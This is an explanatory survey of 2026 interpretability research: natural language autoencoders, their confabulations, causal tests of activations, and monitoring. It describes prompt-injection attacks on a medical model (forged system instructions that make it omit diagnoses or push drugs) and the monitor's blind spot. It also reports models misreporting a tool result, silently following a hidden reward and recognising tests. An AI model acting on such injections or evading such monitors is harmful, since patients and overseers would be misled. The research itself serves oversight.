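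The *verbaliser* is a full copy of the model under study. Its fixed prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains one special token. A model normally converts each token into a vector called an embedding, but here the software replaces the special token's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a large constant. The researchers suspect that a large constant lets the activation pass through the early layers mostly undisturbed until it reaches layers that can interpret it. The verbaliser then writes four or five passages.

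The *reconstructor* is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. It reads the description and nothing else. A learned matrix and offset turn its vector at the last token into a guess at the original activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\text{AR}(z)$ the reconstructor's guess, training tries to make this error small:

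$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE, which compares the error with that of a lazy strategy that always guesses the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing that average gives a squared error of 0.5 for each. If the reconstructor reads the two descriptions and returns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), its squared errors are 0.08 and 0.32, which average 0.2. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

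Training starts with summaries because an untrained copy has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense when given one. The researchers cut passages of text at random points and recorded the activation at each cut. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the text up to the cut and asked which four or five features a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next word. For a passage on Korean history that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude noted that the name of the dynasty needed completing. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This stage gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

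The verbaliser is therefore first trained on another model's guesses about what a model might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases into the descriptions.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes a group of descriptions for each activation, and each description earns a reward equal to minus its reconstruction error. In the small example, the description that led to (0.8, 0.2) earns −0.08. If another description of the same activation led to (0.6, 0.4), it would earn −0.32, and training would make the first kind of wording more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor takes an ordinary training step to get closer to the true activation from each description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives settings for a Qwen model with 8 billion weights. Each run had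 500 rounds, with 256 groups of eight descriptions per round, or about a million descriptions in total.

The reward does not require readable English, and in early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Initial training on the summaries and a penalty that grows as the verbaliser's word choices drift from the ones it started with together prevent this. With both, the autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain took several times as much training as the one before.

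That training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on two machines with eight GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Using the trained verbaliser also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing each token of a 1,000-token résumé at one layer would produce about 500,000 tokens, as much text as several novels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to cover every token once a transcript passes about 10,000 tokens, so an auditor has to choose which tokens to examine.

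People can use Anthropic's autoencoders for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B on Neuronpedia without training their own, as Lin and Chanin (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders*. Each user can make 120 requests an hour, of up to 16 tokens each, so the résumé would need 63 requests. An autoencoder may also keep working after developers adjust the model it was trained on. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of versions retrained to keep a secret word. For most versions, the autoencoder's description of the difference revealed the word.

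### What the descriptions get wrong

Many descriptions contain fluent but false statements, which researchers call confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the ones a reader can check against the original text. They ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages and had a smaller Claude model split each description into claims and grade them. Claims about a passage's theme, such as the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were correct more often than claims that the passage names a certain king or contains a certain quotation. Most false claims were still related to the passage. One description cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's annals, which fit the subject but did not appear in the text.

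The researchers described the activation at each of the last ten tokens of a passage, then counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim in the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. In practice, the researchers looked for recurring themes and put little weight on details that appeared only once. They used this approach to study episodes in which Opus 4.6 replied in Russian or other languages to messages written in English.

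For the hiring model, this would mean believing the descriptions if they keep mentioning a historically Black college, but doubting them on whether it was Howard or Morehouse. That is enough for an investigator checking whether the model registered race, but less useful to an applicant who needs to know which line of the résumé to dispute. Repetition can also mislead because the same verbaliser writes all ten descriptions, so its own tendencies would recur just as facts about the activation would.

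A false claim should not help the reconstructor find the activation, so the reconstructor could help detect false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. The results are noisy for any single description, so the researchers call the reconstructor a weak check on individual claims.

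Researchers disagree about how further training affects accuracy. In Anthropic's tests, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, although the quality of the writing declined. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that the standard training method makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also increases unsupported details. Both results could be right, since the studies used different models and measures.

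Chen attributes part of the problem to asking for a single best guess of the activation. For example, one description might fit activations of −1 and 1 equally often, while another fits 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. The best single guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so they earn the same reward even though 0 is impossible under the first description and the most likely value under the second. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that a description allows. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of confabulation.

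Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list several other weaknesses. The verbaliser is a complete language model, so it could draw inferences that go beyond what the activation encodes, and no one can tell which part of an activation led to which sentence. A probe, which only multiplies and adds, is much less able to introduce information of its own. An autoencoder also covers only one layer, and shows what is encoded there but not how the model computed it. Some information may never be put into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it. These caveats matter most for claims about what a model believes or intends, because the accuracy findings cover only claims about the text it read.

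### Identifying an activation and describing it

The training reward depends on whether the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the description, so a description can score well without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description with two clauses. One says that the state occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second does not change the score, and replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only to the extent that the new words alter the rebuilt vector.

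They compare reconstruction with the Dallas experiment, in which swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the model's answer. If the researchers had been wrong about what the Texas features did, that experiment could have exposed the mistake. Reconstruction does not test claims about what a state does in this way.

Šekrst and Geld also question the advice to treat descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. The advice works for a puzzle like the replies in Russian, where the researchers later found faulty training data, but there may be no other way to check a description of a hidden goal in a production model. Anthropic's researchers can reply that they have indirect checks, since their measure of unspoken test awareness rose and fell as expected when they changed how realistic a test looked. Šekrst and Geld answer that a state encoding "this prompt looks artificial"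 would change in the same way as a belief about being in a test.

The score does not guarantee that descriptions are true, but they could still be mostly true if the statements that help the reconstructor usually happen to be true. Several researchers have measured how far this holds.

Denamganaï used the reconstructor of a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B as a judge. It reads a candidate description $c$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vector it rebuilds and the real activation:

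$$\text{score}(c) = \cos\bigl(\text{AR}(c),\,h\bigr)$$

The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way. Denamganaï treated the verbaliser's description as the true one and compared its score with those of up to eight others. When the others described activations from different conversations, the true description scored highest in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a separate model rewrite the true description to make one claim false while leaving the rest of the wording almost unchanged. In one case, the only edit changed "trademark" to "copyright". The true description scored higher than these altered versions 60.2% of the time across 35 conversations (95% interval: 47% to 73%), where guessing gives 50%.

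The size of the angles explains the result. Even when given the original description, the reconstructor produces an activation about 22 degrees away from the real one. The table adds the average extra error for each kind of change to this 22-degree error, which gives a rough idea of the scores.

| What the reconstructor reads | Extra error | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| The original description | none | 0.927 |
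| The same words with one claim made false | 0.06° | 0.927 |
| The same claims in slightly different words | 1.78° | 0.915 |
| A description of another conversation | 23.86° | 0.696 |

A true description in new words therefore scored worse than a false one in the old words. The explanations were excellent for distinguishing conversations, but the score barely depended on whether a claim was correct.

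The test is small and covers one autoencoder, but there is probably a weak signal in it. Swapping single words without making a checkable claim false produced win rates of 48% to 51%, and swaps that did make a claim false produced higher rates. A more serious weakness, which Denamganaï concedes, is that the test assumes the verbaliser's original description was true. If "trademark" had been a confabulation, the test would have compared two false claims. The result is also weak evidence of what a person would conclude, because someone who reads "trademark" in the description will hardly choose "copyright". The result matters because training tries to reduce the same reconstruction error. If the error hardly changes when a claim becomes false, training will do little to remove false claims.

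Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a similar result in a larger audit of single claims. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen autoencoder's descriptions, changed each one to a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. At the middle of three thresholds, it got worse for only 2.1% of claims. The test is not very sensitive, since in a control it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dividing by that rate would raise 2.1% to about 7.5%, still a small minority. The descriptions reconstructed well overall, even after paraphrase, but the score fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so the reconstructor seems to depend on the gist.

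Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, went further and first trained a verbaliser to produce implausible statements. After reinforcement learning, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, yet it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal autoencoder (0.68 against 0.70, by Denamganaï's account). The normal autoencoder was not very accurate either. A language model judged 21% of its claims plausible at the start of reinforcement learning and 7.6% at the end, though nobody has shown how reliable that judge was. Zhang and Turner found the method more robust to milder interference, such as irrelevant statements in the starting summaries.

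These results come from autoencoders for small open models, and Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 may do better. Even so, the results show that a high FVE is not evidence that a description is true. Denamganaï also reports that Anurin paired one model's verbaliser with another's reconstructor and lost only 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. If descriptions transfer that well between models, much of their content probably summarises the text, which anyone with the transcript could do.

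### Training the model to be decodable

As a possible repair, Denamganaï suggests changing the reward by adding a training term that favours a true description over a matched false one. The reconstructor's output may contain the necessary information, since a small classifier trained on it scored 0.903 at telling original descriptions from ones with superficial word changes, compared with 0.533 for the cosine. Denamganaï has not yet tried the classifier on the descriptions with one false claim.

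Dingeto proposes changing the model under study. In an artificial setting, where stories and marketplace listings were built from templates, the true content of every activation was known. Ordinary autoencoders developed private codes in all five runs, meaning false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on but that a separately trained reconstructor could make little use of. Real autoencoders show less of this. Anthropic's descriptions kept most of their reconstruction score after translation into French. In Denamganaï's test, a rewrite by an outside model typically reduced reconstruction quality by 2.1% of the gap between the original description and one from another conversation.

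Dingeto's method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to the model during its own training. Each one tries to read chosen content from the activations, and the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}$$

where $w$ sets how much the second term counts. A normal probe has to make do with whatever the model happens to store. Here the classifiers' errors also change the model's weights, so the model learns to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear classifier can read. In the artificial setting, the private codes disappeared, and new verbalisers stated the chosen content correctly almost every time.

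Dingeto then continued training a small real model, Pythia-160M, with 64 chosen words. Freshly trained probes detected those words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in an untreated version. The average prediction error rose by 0.010 nats, or about 1% less probability on the correct next token, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Verbalisers improved less. They stated words correctly 44% of the time, up from 6%, so they still omitted or misstated much of what a probe could detect.

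The method also makes lies easier to catch. Dingeto simulated an adversary who inserts a false word into a description, choosing the word to keep the reconstruction score high. The edit removed about 87% of the penalty a lie would normally incur. A probe on the activations still separated true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95 in the treated model, but did no better than chance in the untreated one.

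RECAP protects only the content that somebody chose, and the probe had no advantage on other words. A developer could use it to keep a hiring model's inferences about race readable, for example, but would have to think of disability separately, as with any probe. The effect also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in place. A model may also store content without using it. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen words, the model's behaviour hardly changed. No one has tried the method on a large model.

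### Monitoring medical models

If themes are more reliable than details, these descriptions naturally suit tasks that need only a theme. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tried one such task in November, in *What the model knows but does not say*. They gave Gemma-3-27B hospital discharge letters or medical images containing hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Some instructions were to write a cheerful summary that left out every diagnosis, and others were to recommend two particular drugs while appearing neutral. The instructions were written either as an institutional style guide or as a forged system instruction, which imitates the markers that separate a developer's orders from other text.

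The released Gemma verbaliser described the activation at every token of the model's answer. A separate language model then looked for signs of an attack, once in the descriptions and once in the answer. This second model was not given the letter or image, so the hidden instruction could not hijack it.

| Attack | Hidden in | Form | Caught from descriptions | Caught from answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
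| Omit diagnoses | Letter | Style guide | 98% | 4% |
| Omit diagnoses | Letter | Forged instruction | 90% | 2% |
| Omit diagnoses | Image | Style guide | 95% | 21% |
| Omit diagnoses | Image | Forged instruction | 79% | 32% |
| Recommend drugs | Letter | Style guide | 78% | 24% |
| Recommend drugs | Letter | Forged instruction | 14% | 0% |
| Recommend drugs | Image | Style guide | 95% | 53% |
| Recommend drugs | Image | Forged instruction | 79% | 21% |

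The descriptions did better in all eight conditions, most clearly for omissions. A summary that leaves out a kidney cancer can look normal, but the descriptions of one such answer included the phrase "affirming positive, reassuring language throughout". Two physicians who read a sample of 234 answers also flagged almost none of the omissions. On clean cases, the descriptions produced at most one false alarm in any group of 50 letters or 19 images.

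One false alarm in 50 is a rate of 2%, so this monitor would need a second stage for the same reason a probe does. With so few clean cases, the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

The descriptions revealed attacks better than the answer did, but this is a weak comparison because the attacker designed the answer to look innocent. Hauke and colleagues cite PIShield, a linear classifier on activations that detects prompt injection with average error rates of 0.5% for false alarms and 1.4% for misses. Those figures come from other data, and the study did not compare the two methods directly. PIShield also needs much less compute, since the verbaliser has to write a passage for every token of the answer. The descriptions are more flexible, because covering a new type of attack means adding a clause to the judge's instructions, whereas a classifier needs new examples and new training.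 However, the judge's instructions in this study already described the categories of attack it would meet, so the results don't show that it would detect an unfamiliar one.

In a second experiment, Hauke and colleagues gave the model 20 plainly unsafe medical requests, such as fabricating trial data, and 20 harmless questions. The model refused 14 of the unsafe requests and fulfilled six. While the model was still reading, the descriptions mentioned safety concerns for 11 of the 14 requests it refused and for none of the harmless questions. But the same concerns appeared for the six unsafe requests it fulfilled, so these concerns did not predict a refusal. Explicit refusal language mostly appeared only once the model began to write. A monitor could use the early concerns as a warning before the model writes a harmful answer, although the researchers caution that it would probably also flag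 harmless but sensitive questions.

Results on a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, were mixed. The descriptions exposed 98% of one kind of omission attack and 100% of the other. For the drug recommendations, they caught 34% of the style-guide attacks. They flagged 12% of the forged instructions, but they also flagged 12% of clean letters.

Gemma had the same blind spot. Forged instructions in letters got it to recommend the chosen blood-pressure drug in all 50 cases, more often than any other version of the attack, and the descriptions revealed the attack in only seven. An attacker who learned this would choose that version. Hauke and colleagues did not test attacks built to evade the monitor, which they call the strongest test still to do.

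## Testing whether a state caused a decision

A tool can correctly read a state that had no influence on the model's answer. For example, a hiring model may encode an applicant's race but not use it when it answers Yes. Reading activations usually cannot show whether a state influenced the answer.

A state that becomes active only after a decision can't have caused it. Anthropic found, for example, that the deception features in Claude Opus 4.6 became active only after the model had misreported the maths tool's result. Timing does not settle every case, though. A post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, points out that two features can both be active on a prompt while only one affects the output, because they feed different features later in the model.

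Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, separate three kinds of claim, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model that refuses some harmful requests. The associational claim is that activations at some layer predict refusal. The interventional claim is that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses over a set of prompts. The counterfactual claim concerns a single prompt: the model complied with this request, and a particular change would have made it refuse. In symbols, the first two are

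$$p(\text{refuse}\mid h)\neq p(\text{refuse}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(\text{refuse}\mid do(h:=\tilde h))\neq p(\text{refuse})$$

where $do(h:=\tilde h)$ means that researchers overwrite the activation $h$ with $\tilde h$ and let the rest of the model run. The association would also hold if some earlier state caused both $h$ and the refusal. Even a successful intervention does not show that researchers have found the whole refusal mechanism, or that their edit would work against new jailbreaks.

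Investigators can run the same neural network on the same text with and without a change, which they can't do with a patient or an economy. It is harder to know what the change altered. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without data in which researchers control the concept in question.

### Removing a state

The most direct test deletes a state and lets the model carry on. If a sparse autoencoder has found a set $S$ of features with strengths $f_i$ and directions $d_i$, researchers subtract their contribution:

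$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{i\in S} f_i\,d_i$$

An activation of (4, 3) that contains a feature with direction (1, 0) at strength 3 becomes (1, 3).

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used removal to examine a probe for truth. They instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when judging factual statements True or False. They ranked the model's features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

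Removing 16 features that both lists ranked highly flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing the same numbers of features from the probe's list alone flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Yet removing the features from the probe's list alone shifted the probe's score almost five times as much as removing the shared ones, so most of what this probe measured had little to do with the answer. The model still answered True or False every time, so the flips did not happen because it had stopped working.

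The second list contained features chosen because the answer was sensitive to them, so they were always likely to do better. On data not used for the rankings, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. The best-supported finding is that a probe's weights alone don't identify the causes. A set chosen by also considering how strongly each feature was active flipped 17.6%.

Removing the features also did not make the model more truthful. In one batch of 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from True to False and only four from False to True, without improving accuracy. The deleted features seem to have made the model more likely to answer "True" whether or not the statement was true.

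A state may still matter even if removing it doesn't change the decision, because later layers sometimes compensate for a missing part. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) lists this as a complication for any test of this kind. Setting a feature to zero may also be unusual for the model. Karvonen and Marks avoided this problem in their hiring experiments by moving activations to a neutral midpoint between those for Black and white candidates.

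### Swapping activations between two runs

Researchers can also copy activations from one run of a model into another, a method called activation patching. The copied values come from a real input, so each is at least one the model produces naturally. For example, a hiring model might give a 60% chance of a Yes to one résumé and 45% to another that differs only in the college. If copying the activation at the college's name from the first run into the second raises the second résumé's chance to 57%, the copy has carried over (57 − 45)/(60 − 45), or 80%, of the difference.

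Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared swapping activations with probing them in a small image model they had trained to count black shapes. They ran the model on a one-object picture and a two-object picture that both contained the same square, then copied the square's middle-layer activations from the second run into the first. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes could barely read the total count from those activations. In the final layers, probes read the count from the squares' activations with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations did not change the answer.

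An auditor who relied on probes would have picked out the squares' final-layer activations, which did not affect the answer, and overlooked the middle layers, where the answer could still be changed. The experiment used one small model on an artificial task, and with more objects the swaps often restored only part of the count.

Swapping activations between two inputs can show where a model represents the difference between them, but it doesn't identify which features make up that difference. The activation at "Morehouse" may encode race, prestige and region together, and copying it transfers all three.

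### Steering a planned rhyme

Researchers can test a hypothesis about what a state means by steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations. In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line of verse "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and found that the model represented "rabbit" before it began the second line. IBM Think's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that they changed the output by removing the rabbit concept or inserting "green".

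Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder. They took the autoencoder's description of the activation at the end of the first line and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, then subtracted the first from the second, which should cancel errors that the two share. They added the difference to the real activation at a strength $\alpha$ relative to its size, as Zou and colleagues did with concept vectors. The poem ended "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" without the edit, and one ending with the edit was "a ferocious mouse". Once $\alpha$ reached 0.5, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

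The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation instead of adding to it did not change Opus 4.6's poem. On Haiku 3.5, replacement worked consistently at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan. It may have failed on Opus 4.6 because the model holds its plan at another layer or across several tokens, or because the rebuilt activation is too inaccurate. The experiment is evidence that this state influences the rhyme, but it doesn't show that the state is the whole plan.

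The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at a single token. This made odd answers more common, and it worked better than adding a random vector. However, the effect was fragile and apparently did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

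A state can cause a rhyme without the model having planned it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict the future tokens of a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 even if the model did no planning. For planning, they require a state that causes the later word and also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it. In the larger Qwen-3 models they tested, steering changed the rhyme to the intended sound about 40% of the time, but the words before the rhyme suited the new sound no better than the original words had. By this standard, the "ferocious mouse" example is good evidence that a state influences the ending, but weak evidence that the model chose the earlier words to lead up to it.

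### Right answers by the wrong route

An edit can also put a model into a condition that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this across a wide range of methods and noted that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. The edited model may then give the expected answer through a pathway it doesn't normally use.

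Liu and Chen tested for this by planting such pathways in four language models, the largest with 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt and became active only when an edit pushed the model beyond its normal range. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen found which successful edits had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance from the nearest normal activation identified these edits worse than guessing would, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46.

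Their alternative holds later neurons within the range they show in normal runs that end in the same answer, then measures how much of the answer's lead disappears:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \text{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\text{held}})\bigr)}{\text{typical}\ |D|}$$

$D$ is the gap between the scores of the two candidate answers, and HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. If an edit produces a gap of 4, the restriction reduces it to 1, and the typical gap is 5, the HPC score is 0.6. The score identified wrong-route successes well (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00) when individual neurons left their normal range. On the three larger models, it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal.

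In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits showed signs of working by an abnormal route. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, but the researchers had barred their search method from using the model's genuine direction for the concept. The risk therefore looks greatest when an algorithm searches for any edit that works. Researchers can lower it by choosing the direction from independent data, as Karvonen and Marks did.

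### Tracing influence from feature to feature

An attribution graph tests many possible causes of one output at once. Researchers replace the model's feed-forward parts with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders and use a few features to predict each part's output. Then they calculate how much each active feature directly adds to every later feature and to the score of the model's next token. A feature with a value of 5 might get 3 from one earlier feature, 1.5 from another and 0.5 from the part of the computation that the transcoder did not capture.

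Hanna and Ameisen built graphs of how a model's features influence one another for prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-weight Qwen-3 model continues with "an", the right article for "accountant", and the graph shows accountant features feeding others that promote "an". The researchers then tested the graph by changing planning features, such as the accountant ones, inside the models. Setting these features to zero made the model perform worse where "an" was correct, and multiplying them by five corrected many cases that smaller models had got wrong. Multiplying random features didn't help.

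The calculated effects are exact only if the attention patterns and rescaling steps are frozen at their values on that prompt, which is why the separate check matters. Because attention is frozen, a graph can show that information passed from one token to another, but not why attention went to that token. Each graph also describes only one prompt, and IBM Think reports that even a short one can take hours to trace.

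### Why a harmful purpose produced wrong answers

In a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the cause was in the part of the model that these graphs freeze. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, gave the model 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, or 62 questions. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was not reliably choosing the wrong answer, as it might if it were trying to mislead.

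The researchers first asked whether the harmful context had changed which answer the model represented as correct. A "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases, so this representation was mostly intact. They next asked whether some late layer flipped a correct choice. In ordinary questions, certain attention heads attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward. Under harm pressure, those heads often attended to the wrong option, so the error began before a late layer could flip the choice.

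The remaining explanation was interference with attention itself. A head scores each option by combining features at the option with features at the place where the answer forms:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} q_i\,k_j\,w_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ where the answer forms, $k_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ at the option, and $w_{ij}$ is how much that pair raises or lowers attention. Normally a "need an answer" feature interacts positively with "correct answer". Under harm pressure, a refusal feature interacts negatively with features that detect harm. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. The refusal feature's interaction with "correct answer" was negligible.

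Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this could produce near-random answers. Suppose the "correct answer" feature has strength 2 on the right option and 0.5 on the wrong one, and the harm feature has strengths 1.5 and 0.2, respectively. The "need an answer" feature stays at 1, and the refusal feature is at 1.2 under harm pressure. The two weights are +1 and −1.

| Condition | Right option's score | Wrong option's score | Accuracy in the study |
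|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful purpose | 2.00 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Harmful purpose | 0.20 | 0.26 | 48.1% |
| Refusal feature steered down to 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 93% |
| Harm feature raised to 1.2 on the wrong option | 0.20 | −0.94 | 81% |
| Harm feature lowered to 0 on the right option | 2.00 | 0.26 | Not consistently restored |

The third row shows the main result. On ordinary text, this refusal feature is active where an assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, so Goel and colleagues call it "refuse and redirect". Steering the feature down brought the model back to about 120 correct answers out of 129. The researchers got the same result when they steered only the attention queries of some middle-layer heads. This is strong evidence that the effect passes through attention, and not through some other route by which weaker refusal could make a model more obliging.

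The last row is evidence against the simple account, which predicts that making the right option look harmless should also restore the answer. Harm detection may be spread over many features and layers, so suppressing one leaves the others in place. The refusal feature also interacts with parts of the activation that the dictionary failed to capture, and the researchers have not worked out how.

The results don't explain the 7% of cases in which "correct answer" was stronger on the wrong option. About the same number of questions stayed wrong after steering. If they are the same questions, the harmful context may have changed what the model represented as true in those cases.

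The origin of the behaviour is also unknown. The base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful sentence. That training may have created the mechanism or only extended an existing one to quiz questions. The team asks readers to treat all this as preliminary work, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian or other languages, and researchers found a likely origin for this in training. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne" in one of the conversations, the model still answered in Russian, which ruled out vodka as the cue. In the five conversations they studied, the descriptions of the activations hardly mentioned any foreign language except the one the model then replied in.

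The model seemed so fixed on a user's "real" language that the team suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found such examples, which supports the hypothesis. The likely cause here was a recognisable set of bad data, although philosophers have argued that the reasons why training produced particular weights may be partly beyond explanation. Training a copy of the model without those examples would test the hypothesis directly.

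### Predicting an agent's tool use

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) predicted AI agents' use of external tools but did not control it. Just before each step, their probes took sparse autoencoder features from GPT-OSS 20B or Gemma 3 27B as input. One probe predicted whether the step required a tool, with 75.3% accuracy for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. Another classified upcoming tool calls as low, medium or high risk, with 90.3% and 88.5% accuracy, respectively.

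The risk figures make the probe look better than it is, because 89% of GPT-OSS's tool calls and 87% of Gemma's were low-risk, so always answering "low" would have scored almost as well. The probe was useful mainly because it identified about 70% of the high-risk calls, which include logging in and sending messages outside the company. Probes on raw activations were more accurate than probes on features, but Tatsat and Shater prefer features because an auditor can inspect them.

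Removing the ten most important features changed the GPT-OSS probe's prediction in four of ten test steps. This resembles the removal experiments on the truth probe, but the researchers reran only the probe, not the model. They say the result is not evidence about what controls the agent's tool call, and they leave that test to future work.

Some of these features may not influence the agent's decision to call a tool. Several of the strongest features for tool need have labels such as "numbers and numerical data", which describe the text rather than a choice. In a replay of recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 343 steps that required one, and the probe had indicated a need at about 258 of them. The probe is therefore useful for detecting missed calls. But it learned from labels for what the task required, and at those steps the need it detected did not lead the agent to act. To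 find out whether any of the features drive the choice, researchers would have to change them while the agent is working and see whether it calls the tool.

### What developers and applicants can do with a cause

Developers need to know which state caused a decision, because a state that was present but didn't cause it can lead them to the wrong repair. If Anthropic had treated the misreported maths result as deception, it might have trained the model against lying, when the problem was that the model trusted its own earlier answer over its tool's output. In the language case, finding the cause identified data to remove. Harm pressure is harder to fix because the refusal feature also seems to help the model redirect people who ask for a diagnosis or a fake invoice, so turning it down everywhere would probably weaken those responses too.

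An applicant has little use for an average over 129 questions and would want to know whether their own résumé would have received a different answer. In an invented example, the model gives the applicant a 31% chance of a Yes. Moving the encoded race to a neutral midpoint raises the chance to 58%, while a random edit of the same size raises it only to 32%. The company could then tell the applicant that the model's representation of race had lowered their chances by about 27 points. The applicant could dispute this statement, and another expert with access to the model could check it. The explanation would be incomplete, since other states may have mattered as much.

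Running the résumé again without the alumni line would often be enough, and it takes less work than editing the model's internal state. The edit becomes necessary when the employer replies that the model treated the line as a sign of the college's prestige, not of the applicant's race.

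## Testing whether a reading is true

Researchers have no independent way to check readings of the internal states that overseers most want to know about. A company that runs a probe for cyberattack requests can check it by reading the conversations it flags. Nobody can check in this way whether a model recognised a test, because there is no record of what it recognised, and the only instruments that might reveal this are the ones whose accuracy is in doubt.

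In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest to find out how reliable a detector is. They consider several workarounds and judge them valuable but insufficient on their own.

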